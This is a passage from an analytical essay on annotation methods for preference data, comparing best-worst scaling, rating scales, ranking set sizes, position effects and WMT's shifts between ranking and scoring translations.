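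Marking only the best and worst leaves the middle two candidates unordered, but this usually loses little information. The annotator probably found those two close, so their order would be partly luck. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a best–worst answer about four equally good candidates gives as much information as 3.58 independent comparisons, compared with 3.83 for a full ranking and 1.5 for a choice of the best alone.

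People seem to find the middle of a list hardest to reproduce. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* (Liang, Glover and Hawkins, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 people ranked ten life values, such as benevolence and power, twice within minutes. The value in sixth place changed for 81% of them, compared with 54% for first place and 62% for last. This is partly because an item in the middle can move up or down, while an item at either end can move only one way.

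The moon answers are an exception. The open pair, B and C, is both easy to judge and important, because B is correct and C is false. Best–worst scaling instead makes the annotator decide which of the two false answers, C and D, is worse, which is harder.

### Composing and scoring the sets

With more than four items, overlapping sets can settle the middle pairs. Suppose the chatbot produces a fifth moon answer, E, which is nonsense, and one annotator consistently prefers A to B to C to D to E. Five items make five possible sets of four:

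| Set | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A | D |
| A, B, C, E | A | E |
| A, B, D, E | A | E |
| A, C, D, E | A | E |
| B, C, D, E | B | E |

The usual score is a simple count:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times best} - \text{times worst}}{\text{times shown}}$$

Each answer appears four times. A scores 4/4 = 1, B scores 0.25, C scores 0, D scores −0.25 and E scores −1. These scores give the full order, with B above C because B was marked best in the set that didn't include A.

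The distances between these scores mean little. A is 0.75 ahead of B only because it wins every set it is in, and it would get the same score if it were barely better. The scores reflect real distances only when annotators waver or disagree, so that close items are ranked in different orders. This is why Mohammad and Kiritchenko, in *Best-Worst Scaling vs. Rating Scale Annotation*, recommend judging best–worst data by split-half reliability instead of ordinary inter-annotator agreement. If two words are equally positive, annotators should disagree about which is best, and their disagreement correctly brings their scores closer.

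A thousand items make about 41 billion possible sets of four, so researchers use a small random selection, commonly between 1.5*N* and 2*N* sets, where *N* is the number of items. With 2*N* sets, each item appears eight times. Hollis and Westbury (2018), in *When is best-worst best?*, add that no two items should appear together more than once and that no two participants should see the same set. Both rules increase the number of different comparisons. Items that never appear together can still be compared through others. If "love" is ranked above "phone" in one set and "phone" above "bladder" in another, "love" probably belongs above "bladder".

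This design needs a large pool of items that people can compare on one property, such as how positive a word is. Four chatbot answers to one prompt make only one set of four. The two unmarked answers, B and C, will both score 0 until another annotator marks one of them best or worst. Adding answers to other prompts would force annotators to compare unrelated answers, such as an explanation of the moon and advice on tax.

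### 3,207 terms, scored and compared

The most direct test of sets of four against scoring is Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*. Crowd workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English terms are. Of these, 1,621 were single words, and the rest were short phrases with a negator such as "no", a modal verb such as "might" or an adverb of degree such as "very".

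For the rating scale, twenty workers scored each term from −4 to 4. For best–worst scaling, ten workers marked the most positive and the most negative term in each of 6,414 sets of four, and each term appeared in eight sets. Both methods used 64,140 answers.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad then measured split-half reliability by randomly dividing the answers for each term or set in half. Over 100 splits, it averaged 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was wider with fewer answers, especially at 5*N* or below. Ratings reached 0.95 only with ten answers per term in each half, or about 32,000 answers. Best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with two answers for each of 1.5*N* sets, which is 3*N* or about 9,600 answers.

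The difference was largest for some of the phrases:

| Terms | Number | Best–worst | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 1,621 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with an adverb of degree | 724 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Phrases with a modal | 418 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Positive phrases with a modal | 272 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Phrases with a negator | 444 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negator | 83 | 0.79 | 0.17 |

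Kiritchenko and Mohammad conclude that best–worst scaling helps most with linguistically complex items. The similarity of the items may also matter, because phrases such as "nothing wrong" are probably all mildly positive, and a correlation drops when the items hardly differ. But workers did disagree more about positive phrases with a negator, with a standard deviation of 1.17 points in their ratings, compared with 0.81 for all terms.

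The researchers also asked workers to rate 180 terms a second time, minutes to days later. The rating changed in 37% of cases, by an average of 1.27 points. They report no repeat test for best–worst answers, so their figures compare the methods between groups of people, not within one person.

Mohammad's *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* later used best–worst scaling to score more than 20,000 English words for valence (pleasantness), arousal (emotional intensity) and dominance (sense of control). It reports ratings much more reliable than those in existing lexicons.

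### The luck of the draw

Kiritchenko and Mohammad's split favors best–worst scaling because both halves contain answers to the same sets. A term that happened to be grouped with very positive terms will score too low in both halves, and this shared error raises the correlation between them.

The random choice of sets can have a large effect on a term's score, even if annotators never make a mistake. A term that is more positive than a share *p* of all the terms will be the most positive in a random set of four with probability *p*³ and the most negative with probability (1 − *p*)³. A term exactly in the middle should, on average, be best in one of its eight sets and worst in another, for a score of 0. If by chance it is best twice and never worst, it scores 0.25.

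Even with perfect annotators, scores from two separately drawn collections of 2*N* sets would correlate at only about 0.90 across all terms. Splitting the answers to a single collection would give a correlation of 1. In the experiment, best–worst scores correlated with ratings at 0.93, roughly the most that the random drawing of sets would allow.

Hollis and Westbury avoid this problem by giving every worker different sets. With perfect annotators and 10*N* different sets in each half, the correlation would be about 0.98 again. Reaching 0.95 would take about 4*N* answers, and more with real annotators. So best–worst scaling may well need fewer answers than ratings, but the difference is probably smaller than 3*N* against 10*N*.

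The weakness also affects one of Kiritchenko and Mohammad's practical conclusions. They found the same reliability with 1*N*, 1.5*N* and 2*N* sets when the total number of answers was equal, and concluded that a project can add either more sets or more annotators per set. But a test that uses the same sets in both halves can't detect the benefit of adding new sets.

### Faces and reading times

Burton, Burton and colleagues (2019), in *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions*, avoided the problem in one experiment by drawing new sets for each session. They asked 332 people how distinctive 30 faces were, and asked again at least three days later. Half rated each face from 1 to 9, and the other half marked the most and least distinctive faces in sets of five. The average correlation between a person's two sessions was 0.66 for best–worst scaling and 0.53 for ratings. In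 another experiment, on trustworthiness, the figures were 0.76 and 0.63.

Everyone gave 30 answers per session, but people in the best–worst group saw each face five times, while the others rated each face once. Best–worst scaling's advantage in reliability also shrank when Burton and colleagues averaged over more people. For distinctiveness, averages over eight people had a reliability of 0.70 with best–worst scaling and 0.66 with ratings. With fifty people, the figures were 0.95 and 0.93.

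Scores can be reliable and still wrong, and nobody knows the true positivity of a word. Hollis and Westbury therefore tested how well scores for about a thousand words predicted behaviour, mainly how quickly people recognise a string of letters as a word. They compared scores from their own best–worst judgements with scores that other researchers had collected.

For pleasantness, the property closest to positivity, best–worst scores predicted recognition times better than ratings did when each word had one, two or four answers. With eight answers there was no clear difference, and with sixteen the ratings predicted them better.

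The largest gain was for the age at which people think they learned a word. Best–worst scores accounted for 44% of the variation in recognition times, and direct estimates for 35%. However, the two did equally well when Hollis and Westbury compared them with tests of which words children know at each age. The best–worst scores were also more closely related to word length. If people pick long words as the late ones, and long words also take longer to recognise, this bias would look like better prediction. Hollis and Westbury raise this possibility and recommend using more than one method.

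### A slider instead

Han, Yu and colleagues (*Baby Bear*, 2024) accept best–worst scaling as the standard and look for a cheaper method with similar results. Their reference is an iterated version modelled on the sorting algorithm Quicksort. Annotators first mark the best and worst of four product reviews, where "best" means most positive. Each later set contains those two reviews, as fixed markers, and two new ones. New reviews that beat the upper marker go into the top group, those that lose to the lower marker go into the bottom group, and the rest go into the middle. Repeating this within each group gives 9 groups after two rounds and 27 after three.

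The procedure takes a lot of work because every round goes through all the reviews again. Han and colleagues compared it with three direct scales, which were seven labelled options, a slider, and a blank line that annotators click on. They tried each scale as a single question and as separate questions about positive and negative feelings. Ten people judged each of 100 reviews in each version.

The single slider was the fastest. With only one annotator per review, sliders also agreed noticeably better with the iterated ranking than the other scales did. When the researchers averaged ten answers, the slider and the seven-option scale both had a correlation of 0.88 with the reviewers' star ratings. Han and colleagues conclude that researchers can comfortably use a direct scale.

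This is good evidence against assuming that best–worst scaling is always worth the effort, but star ratings may favor scales because they are themselves absolute scores. The reference ranking is also not fully reliable, because only one worker judged each set and a single mistake about a marker can put a review in the wrong group.

Product reviews are also easy to judge, since most reviewers say plainly whether they liked the product. When Han and colleagues used the slider for 8,000 replies written by people and chatbots in short conversations, the correlation between annotators was only about 0.3. They didn't try best–worst scaling on these replies, so it is unclear whether comparing them would have helped.

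### Models as annotators

Recent projects still use sets of four for short texts. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a study of excessive praise by language models, had annotators mark the most and least intense praise in each of 718 sets of four sentences. The researchers compared the resulting scores with models' estimates of intensity.

In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), three language models marked the best and worst texts in 2,000 sets of historical survey texts, and seven postgraduates did the same for small samples as a check. The worst text was easier to identify than the best, which the researchers attributed to their data.

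Models also make it practical to collect far more sets. *CHEER-Ekman* (2025), on emotion in text, reports that results improved markedly up to 24*N* sets and were best at 36*N*. At 36*N*, each sentence appears in 144 sets, compared with eight in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's experiment. Part of the gain may come from averaging out the effect of which sentences happen to be grouped together, which influences scores even when the judge is perfectly consistent.

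### What the two marks cost in time

Kiritchenko and Mohammad held the number of answers equal, but not the time, and they considered the mental effort of each method too hard to measure in their study. To reach a reliability of 0.95, best–worst workers gave far fewer answers than rating-scale workers but read slightly more. They read 3*N* sets of four, or 12*N* terms, while rating-scale workers read 10*N* terms.

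Reading adds little to the annotator's effort when the items are single words. Hollis and Westbury's online participants took about a minute for 20 sets, or three seconds per set. Sentences take longer to read, which adds noticeably to the effort. In *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks*, Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) had four trained linguists look for bias in messages that praised coworkers. The linguists took 25 seconds on average to assign a sentence to a category of bias, and 60 seconds to mark the most and least biased of four sentences.

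A set therefore took 2.4 times as long as a single label. If the same ratio applied to Kiritchenko and Mohammad's terms, 3*N* sets would take as long as 7.2*N* ratings, and the saving would fall from 70% to 28%. With 4*N* sets, it would be about 4%.

In Glenn and colleagues' study, the whole job took about 4.5 times as long with best–worst scaling (about 3.5 hours per annotator instead of 45 minutes) because the 107 sentences needed about two sets each. The resulting scores were finer, but they correlated at 0.72 with a much simpler measure, the share of annotators who had found any bias in the sentence.

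Best–worst scaling is especially wasteful when the property being rated is rare. Only 452 of 4,224 sentences in a larger collection from the same company showed bias. Nearly two-thirds of random sets of four would contain no biased sentence, yet annotators would still have to name the most biased one. The scores are also relative to the collection, so adding sentences later requires new sets that combine them with old ones.

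Best–worst scaling also takes longer than ranking if the annotator sees many sets instead of one list. Liang and colleagues had a second group of 100 people judge the ten life values twice, using 11 sets of five or six values. The average rank correlation between the two attempts was 0.69, compared with 0.47 for people who ranked the whole list. But the best–worst survey took 8.6 minutes and the ranking survey took 4.6. If people had used the extra time to rank the list again and the researchers had averaged the results, the correlation for ranking might have risen to about 0.6.

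To find the best and worst in a single set of four long chatbot answers, an annotator has to read all four, and can then order the middle two without reading anything new. By the Plackett–Luce calculation, ordering the middle two adds 7% to the information in the annotator's judgment, so it is worth doing if it adds less than 7% to the time.

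## How does the number of candidates shown affect effort and error?

In theory, larger sets save reading time, but people may reread candidates, forget them, or take less care over the lower places. Surveys about buses suggest that the lower places in a ranking are noisier than the top ones, although the statistical model may account for part of this pattern. A rough calculation that allows for the noise favors sets of three to five candidates, with little difference among those sizes.

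### A minute for the prompt, half a minute for each answer

Suppose an annotator needs 60 seconds to read a prompt, 30 seconds to read each candidate and 10 seconds to decide which of two candidates is better. Judging one pair then takes 60 + 60 + 10 = 130 seconds.

An annotator can rank four candidates without comparing all six pairs. After comparing A with B, C with D, and then the two winners, the annotator has three candidates in order and needs at most two more comparisons to place the fourth. The ranking therefore takes at most five comparisons and 60 + 120 + 50 = 230 seconds. Judging the six pairs separately would take 780 seconds. Sorting nine candidates takes up to 19 comparisons, or 520 seconds.

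| Set size | Comparisons | Total time | Per implied pair | Per bit | Per independent comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 130 s | 130 s | 130 s | 130 s |
| 4 | 5 | 230 s | 38 s | 50 s | 60 s |
| 9 | 19 | 520 s | 14 s | 28 s | 42 s |

The last column divides the time by the number of independent comparisons a ranking is worth under the Plackett–Luce model, which is 3.8 for four candidates and 12.3 for nine. On this measure, a set of nine is 1.4 times as efficient as a set of four, compared with 2.7 times when counting implied pairs.

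Larger sets always take less time per implied pair or per bit. The time per independent comparison falls to about 39 seconds for sets of around twenty, then slowly rises because each extra candidate takes longer to sort into place. Following this model would mean asking annotators to rank twenty chatbot answers at once, so the model must leave out something important about people.

Sorting nine options can take 19 comparisons if none of the results can be assumed in advance. *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue* (Bradley and Daly, 1994) describes a Dutch survey about train services in which a computer showed people pairs of options until it could infer their full order of nine. This took about 13 choices on average and never more than 16. Sixteen choices between two options can distinguish only 65,536 of the 362,880 possible orders, so the software presumably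 filled in pairs where one option was plainly better, such as a faster train at a lower fare. Pairs of chatbot answers can rarely be filled in this way.

### Reading accounts for nearly all of the saving

Ranking four candidates takes 550 seconds less than judging six separate pairs. The annotator saves 300 seconds by reading the prompt once instead of six times, 240 by reading each candidate once instead of three times, and only 10 by making one fewer comparison.

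Scoring candidates together has the same advantage. If each score takes 10 seconds, scoring four candidates on one screen takes 220 seconds, slightly less than ranking them. Scoring the same four on separate occasions takes 400 seconds, so the saving comes from showing the candidates together rather than from ranking.

Comparing one ranking with six separate pairs is also unfair, because the six pairs provide more information. One ranking provides as much information as 3.8 separate pairs, which take 498 seconds, so ranking saves 54% of the time rather than 71%.

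Even that saving assumes that the annotator forgets the prompt and candidates before each new pair. If the six pairs appeared one after another and the annotator remembered everything, judging them would take 240 seconds, about as long as the ranking. Feng and colleagues never had their students judge two pairs from the same question in a row, so that short-term memory wouldn't make the judgements look more consistent. This tests consistency better, but the students had to read far more.

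### When annotators have to reread

The model assumes that annotators remember every candidate they have read. If they instead reread both candidates before every comparison, a pair still takes 130 seconds, but a ranking of four takes 60 + 5 × 70 = 410 seconds, or 107 seconds per independent comparison. The figure is 101 for sets of five, 107 for six and 113 for nine. Rereading alone therefore makes five the best size and removes most of ranking's advantage over separate pairs.

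Rereading matters more when the candidates are long. If each takes three minutes to read, judging a separate pair takes 430 seconds. Ranking four takes 217 seconds per independent comparison, about half as long, if the annotator reads each candidate once. If the annotator rereads the candidates before every comparison, ranking takes 498 seconds per independent comparison, which is longer than judging a separate pair.

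Most annotators probably fall between these extremes, looking back to check a detail without rereading the whole answer. But long answers are the hardest to remember, so annotators are most likely to reread the candidates that take longest to read.

### Nine bus services along a metre stick

Much of the evidence about error comes from stated-preference surveys, in which economists and transport researchers ask people to choose between or rank hypothetical options, such as bus services with different fares and travel times. These researchers usually analyze rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which they call the exploded or rank-ordered logit. The model treats a ranking of nine options as eight successive choices.

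Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, extended the model to let the noise differ from one choice to the next. At the *k*-th choice, the probability of picking option *i* is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_k r_i}}{\sum_{j \text{ remaining}} e^{s_k r_j}}$$

The scale factor for the first choice, *s*₁, is set at 1. A value of 0.5 for a later choice means people choose as if their errors were twice as large. If one of two options is better by one unit of quality, people pick it 73% of the time at a scale of 1, 62% at 0.5 and 55% at 0.2. Hausman and Ruud found that choices became noisier towards the bottom of the ranking.

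Bradley and Daly found the same among about 300 Stockholm bus commuters. In interviews at home, each person ranked three sets of nine cards. One set varied the service (fare, punctuality, travel time and whether passengers had to change buses), another the facilities at the bus stop, and the third the vehicle. The interviewer put the best possible option at one end of a metre stick and the worst possible at the other, and the commuter arranged the nine cards between them.

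| Choice | Service | Bus stop | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 3rd | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 4th | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 5th | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 6th | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 7th | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 8th | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

All the later factors are significantly below 1. In two of the three sets, the sixth choice was the noisiest and the last two were slightly less noisy. This fits the repeat test by Liang and colleagues, in which the middle of a list of life values changed more often than either end.

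Besides the difference in noise, Bradley and Daly found that their model fitted the data significantly better when they let the importance of each feature, such as the fare, vary from one place in the ranking to the next. They note that Ben-Akiva, Morikawa and Shiroishi had found similar shifts. People may therefore apply different standards when they sort the options they dislike. If annotators do the same, a reward model would learn something slightly different from the pairs at the bottom of a ranking than from the pairs at the top, and collecting more rankings wouldn't correct the difference.

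Bradley and Daly (1994) recommend using only the first three or four places of a ranking, estimating the noise at each place, and encouraging people to give the lower places as much attention as the top. In *Not bored yet*, Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) disputed the 1994 finding about fatigue over a series of choices, but did not dispute the one about lower ranks.

To check that their method hadn't created the pattern, Bradley and Daly simulated rankings in which the noise stayed constant. The estimated factors were between 0.91 and 1.33, and none differed significantly from 1. But the simulated errors followed the Gumbel distribution, as the model assumes, so the simulation didn't test what would happen if real people's errors followed another distribution.

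### Consistent people can look careless

Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, examined that possibility. In their main example, options A, B and C have qualities of 2.2, 1.1 and 0. As in the Plackett–Luce model, people rank the options by quality plus a random error, and nobody gets tired or careless. But the errors are uniform instead of Gumbel, meaning that every value within a fixed range is equally likely. Out of 96 people, the average result would be:

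| Order | People |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 44 |
| A, C, B | 20 |
| B, A, C | 20 |
| B, C, A | 5 |
| C, A, B | 5 |
| C, B, A | 2 |

Overall, 84 of the 96 people (88%) rank A above C, but only 20 of the 25 who put B first (80%) do. People who put B first have probably underrated A, since B would be unlikely to beat it otherwise, and this also makes them more likely to rank C above A. With Gumbel errors, this effect cancels out exactly. The Plackett–Luce model assumes Gumbel errors, so it predicts from how often each option comes first that 90% of these 25 people will put A second. Under the model, the observed 80% implies that people took less care over their second choice.

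In simulations with 500 people, the estimated scale factor for the second choice was about 1 with Gumbel errors, about 0.66 with uniform, normal or logistic errors, and 0.46 with two-peaked errors. When people ranked five options with normal errors, the factors for the second, third and fourth choices were 0.82, 0.71 and 0.63. Yan and Yoo also found the effect in sets of four options, which they based on a real survey about electricity suppliers.

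Much of the decline over the first four choices in Stockholm could therefore be an artefact. This is harder to claim for the sixth to eighth choices, where factors are as low as 0.13, but the simulations stop at five options, so they don't show how large the artefact would be for later choices.

Assuming the wrong distribution also moves the estimated qualities closer together. In the example with uniform errors, a model fitted only to people's first choices puts A and B at 2.21 and 1.27, with C fixed at 0. A model fitted to the full rankings puts them at 1.85 and 0.88. The order is still correct, but the full-ranking model overrates C, predicting that it gets 10% of first places when the true share is 7%. Full rankings do give more precise estimates. With 100 people, the standard deviation of A's estimated quality was 0.24 for full rankings and 0.43 for first choices.

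Splitting complete rankings into implied pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did, avoids this particular problem. If people sort by their own impressions, 88% will rank A above C whether or not B is in the set. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the implied pairs will therefore converge to the same quality estimates as one trained on separate comparisons of the same pairs. This agreement may matter more to a project than the 6% of information that splitting a ranking of four loses.

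### Six game consoles and four buses

In *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*, Nair, Bhat and colleagues reanalysed two real surveys with a probit model, which assumes normal rather than Gumbel errors. They cite Foster and Mourato's *Testing for consistency in contingent ranking experiments* (2002) as one of the earlier studies that found estimates shrink as a model uses more of each ranking.

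In one survey, 91 Dutch students ranked six gaming platforms. Noise was significantly higher at three of the lower ranks under the logit model, but at none under the probit model. Nair and colleagues take this as very strong evidence that the apparent unreliability comes from using the wrong model. But the probit estimates of noise were still higher at every lower rank, and the survey may have been too small to detect a real but modest decline in reliability.

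The other survey is more relevant to sets of four. Bus operators in Hong Kong ranked four hypothetical vehicles that differed in fuel, price, range and other features, giving 903 usable rankings. The lower ranks were significantly noisier even in the probit model, although the logit model greatly exaggerated the difference. Nair and colleagues conclude that reliability may decline somewhat at the lower ranks.

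The probit model can err in the opposite direction. In simulations with Gumbel errors, its estimates grew as more of each ranking was included, which could hide a real loss of care. The result for the four buses is more convincing because the extra noise appeared despite this bias.

### The best set size when lower places are noisy

The Stockholm factors can be added to the time model. The information in a choice is proportional to the square of its scale factor, so a choice with a factor of 0.5 is worth a quarter as much. Choosing the best of *m* equally good candidates is then worth

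$$2\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right) s_k^2$$

independent comparisons, where the unit is a comparison made with as much care as a first choice. On this basis, a ranking of nine is worth between 3.2 and 5.3 comparisons instead of 12.3. The first four choices provide 80% to 93% of that, which supports the advice to ignore the rest.

These are the resulting times in seconds per independent comparison, using the original reading times and no rereading:

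| Set size | Constant noise | Service | Bus stop | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 3 | 77 | 97 | 104 | 111 |
| 4 | 60 | 85 | 105 | 111 |
| 5 | 52 | 76 | 106 | 112 |
| 6 | 48 | 79 | 108 | 123 |
| 9 | 42 | 98 | 133 | 163 |

The best set size is five with the noise from the service cards and three with the noise from the other two card sets, although sizes four and five are within 2% of the best in those two cases. Sets of nine do worse than separate pairs in the same two cases, because the annotator spends a lot of time on places in the ranking that carry almost no information.

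The calculation assumes that the second choice in a set of four is as noisy as the second choice in a set of nine, though it may be easier with fewer options left. It also assumes that the Stockholm factors are accurate. If they are partly an artefact, the correct figures lie between the constant-noise column and the other three, and the best set is larger. Rereading, in contrast, makes the best set smaller. Four is a reasonable compromise, but the calculation doesn't show that it is clearly better than three or five.

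### Surveys that vary the number of options

Other researchers varied the number of options directly and asked people to pick only the best. This tests whether showing more options makes people less consistent, though not how they rank the remaining options.

Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, asked people in Chile to choose between travel routes. They varied the number of routes, the number of features describing each route, the number and range of values for those features, and the number of choices each person made. All five affected how consistently people chose. None systematically affected willingness to pay, such as how much people would pay for a shorter journey.

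If showing more candidates only adds noise, a project can compensate by collecting more answers, which wouldn't help if the larger set changed what annotators care about. The Stockholm rankings were less reassuring, but they required people to order all nine options, including those they liked least.

A British follow-up, *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates*, also gave different people designs of different complexity. Complexity had a smaller effect than expected, and some of the more complex designs produced less noise. The paper concludes that people can cope adequately with large numbers of options, features and choices. Although an extra option can make a choice harder, it can also make it easier, for example by showing what a really good option looks like.

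People also differ in how much complexity they can handle. Burton and Rigby (2012), in *The Self Selection of Complexity in Choice Experiments*, let people choose whether to see three, four or six options at a time. Thirty per cent chose six, and those whose early answers had been the least noisy were the most likely to do so. If a project lets annotators pick their own set size, larger sets may therefore appear to produce better data only because better annotators picked them. To test the effect of size, the project would have to assign sizes at random. It could still offer larger sets to annotators who have already proved consistent.

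*Ranks in Sensory Measurement*, an article about judging things such as tastes and smells, describes ranking as often cheaper, faster and easier than rating, particularly for five to ten objects. It adds that few people can compare five objects at once. Both can be true if people sort a larger set a few objects at a time, as the time model assumes. They then have to remember or revisit the rest, which is easier with a row of short descriptions than with several pages of text.

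### Long answers

Exam scripts resemble long chatbot answers more closely than bus services do. British researchers who compared exam standards between years used to ask judges for many pairwise comparisons. According to *An investigation of standard maintaining in GCSE English using a rank-ordering method*, this was time-consuming and tedious for the judges, so in 2005 Bramley developed a method in which judges rank larger sets of scripts instead. OpenAI's researchers moved from pairs to larger sets for the same reason.

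Ranking chatbot answers might save time over judging them in pairs. Students in Feng and colleagues' study took 10.4 minutes for each hard pair. A ranking of six answers is worth about seven independent comparisons, which would take 74 minutes at that rate.

If each answer has 950 tokens, half the average length of a hard task, and students read 260 tokens a minute, reading six answers once would take 22 minutes. At that speed, about three minutes of the time spent on each pair is left for the decision. Sorting six answers takes up to ten decisions, so the ranking would take about 52 minutes. If the students had to reread both answers before every decision, it would take 104 minutes. A set of six could therefore save 30% of the time or add 40%, depending mainly on how well people remember what they have read.

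The students may also have spent more time on hard pairs partly because the answers were longer. Feng and colleagues attribute the extra time to the difficulty of telling similar answers apart, but some of the answers in the easy pairs came from very small models, which may have written less.

None of the main projects described so far tested whether four is the best number of long answers to show. Ouyang and colleagues used several set sizes but reported agreement for all of them together. Katkuri and colleagues compared set sizes, but they used pictures, and their annotator was a language model.

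A simple, direct test would be to randomly assign annotators to sets of two, four or six answers to the same prompts, record the time they take, and later ask other annotators to judge a sample of the implied pairs separately. If pairs at the bottom of larger sets matched the separate judgements less often than equally close pairs at the top, annotators would be taking less care over the lower places. Comparing the pairs directly would also avoid assuming a distribution for people's errors.

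### First on the screen

Annotators may favor the first or last candidate in a set of any size. Suppose four candidates are equally good, but being shown first adds 0.5 to a candidate's apparent quality. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the first candidate will then win 35% of the time instead of 25%. In a pair, the same advantage would raise its chances from 50% to 62%. In a full ranking of four, the advantage affects all three implied comparisons that include the first candidate.

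Language models judging answers can be very sensitive to the order in which the answers appear. Feng and colleagues showed three models 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, gave inconsistent verdicts on 76% of the pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25%. These figures include some random variation, since a model may change its verdict even when the order stays the same. The study doesn't isolate the effect of order on people, because different students judged the two orders and may have disagreed for other reasons.

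Showing a pair in both orders takes two tasks, but a set of four has 24 orders and a set of nine has 362,880. Projects with larger sets therefore have to shuffle the candidates, as Ziegler and colleagues did when they compared finished models. Shuffling prevents a position effect from favoring one system, but the effect still adds noise to every ranking.

Shuffling also makes a position effect easy to detect. In 1,000 best-of-four choices, annotators should choose each position about 250 times if position has no effect, with a standard deviation of 14. If they chose the first position 350 times, they would clearly be favoring it. The project could then add a term for position to the reward model's training loss, so that the model's scores reflect the quality of an answer and not where it appeared on the screen.

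## Why did machine translation evaluation stop ranking five outputs at a time?

WMT is an annual competition in which companies and research groups translate the same texts and people judge the results. It began in 2006 as a workshop and later became the Conference on Machine Translation. Its organisers have switched between rankings and scores, and between showing annotators one translation and showing them several, which makes WMT the longest practical test of both choices. They dropped rankings in 2017 because annotators still didn't agree well with each other, and because rankings didn't measure absolute quality and were awkward to combine into one order of systems. They have used scores since then, but in 2026 they went back to showing several translations at once.

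The data that WMT (2026) lists from past campaigns include rankings for 2008 to 2015 and plain scores from 2016. Simplified a little, the main methods were:

| Years | Translations on the screen | Annotator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | up to five | two scores for each, or an order |
| 2008–2016 | up to five | an order, with ties |
| 2016–2023 | one | a score from 0 to 100 |
| 2024–2025 | one | marked errors and a score from 0 to 100 |
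| 2026 | three | marked errors and a score from 0 to 100 |

### Scoring five translations or ranking them

In the early campaigns, annotators scored each translated sentence from 1 to 5 for adequacy (how much of the meaning it kept) and separately for fluency. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) compared this method with ranking during the 2007 campaign, in which more than 100 people did 330 hours of work.

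For both tasks, annotators saw up to five translations of a sentence on one screen, beside the original and a human translation. The test therefore comes close to changing only the type of answer while keeping the display the same, which most studies don't do. The answer boxes were also similar. In the published screenshot of the ranking task, the annotator gives each translation a number from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and two translations can share a number. These numbers form a five-point scale, but they only compare translations on the same screen.

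To compare the methods fairly, the team also turned the scores into pairwise results: better, worse or tied.

| Answer | Raw agreement between annotators | Corrected for chance | Same annotator twice, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy score | 38% | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Fluency score | 40% | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Pairs implied by adequacy scores | 54% | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Pairs implied by fluency scores | 52% | 0.28 | 0.54 |
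| Pairs implied by rankings | 58% | 0.37 | 0.62 |

Annotators agreed more when ranking translations than when scoring them, but nearly half of that difference disappears when the scores are also converted to pairwise comparisons. This is because matching another person's exact score is harder than agreeing on which translation is better.

The rest of the rankings' lead depends on how often people tied outputs. Callison-Burch and colleagues set chance agreement at one third, which assumes that "better", "worse" and "tied" were equally likely. If people who ranked had tied only a tenth of the pairs, chance agreement would have been 41.5%, and the 0.37 for rankings would have fallen to 0.29, about the same as for the scores.

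Annotators took 26 seconds per sentence to score translations and 20 to rank them. But scoring required two numbers for each translation and ranking required one, so the times don't show that ranking is faster for a single overall judgement.

The largest improvement came from having annotators rank only a highlighted phrase of up to 15 words. Corrected agreement rose to 0.54 and the time fell to 11 seconds.

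Annotators had no guidelines on what separated a 3 from a 4, and Callison-Burch and colleagues noticed that many used the scores to rank the outputs anyway. The team recommended replacing the two scores with rankings, and WMT did so. According to *Manual Metrics*, an online survey of evaluation methods, Vilar and colleagues argued in the same year for comparing just two systems at a time, which also improved agreement.

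### Ten pairs per screen and no obvious winner

A ranking of five translations implies ten pairs. WMT pooled the pairs from all annotators and had to turn them into one published order of systems, and the result could depend on the formula. Suppose two systems each took part in 100 pairs:

| System | Wins | Ties | Losses | Share won | Share won or tied | Share won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
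| X | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40% | 70% | 57% |
| Y | 50 | 5 | 45 | 50% | 55% | 53% |

Y leads if only wins count, and X leads under the other two formulas. WMT used versions of all three over the years. The choice of formula can favor one kind of system, because a system that resembles the others will tie with them more often. In 2007 most entrants used the same statistical technique, so a formula that rewarded ties would have put an unusual system at a disadvantage.

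When the pairwise comparisons from different annotators are pooled, sometimes no overall order matches the majority on every pair, even though each annotator's ranking is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three systems X, Y, Z from best to worst, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. If WMT puts X first, it contradicts the two annotators who ranked Z above X, and putting Y or Z first creates the same problem.

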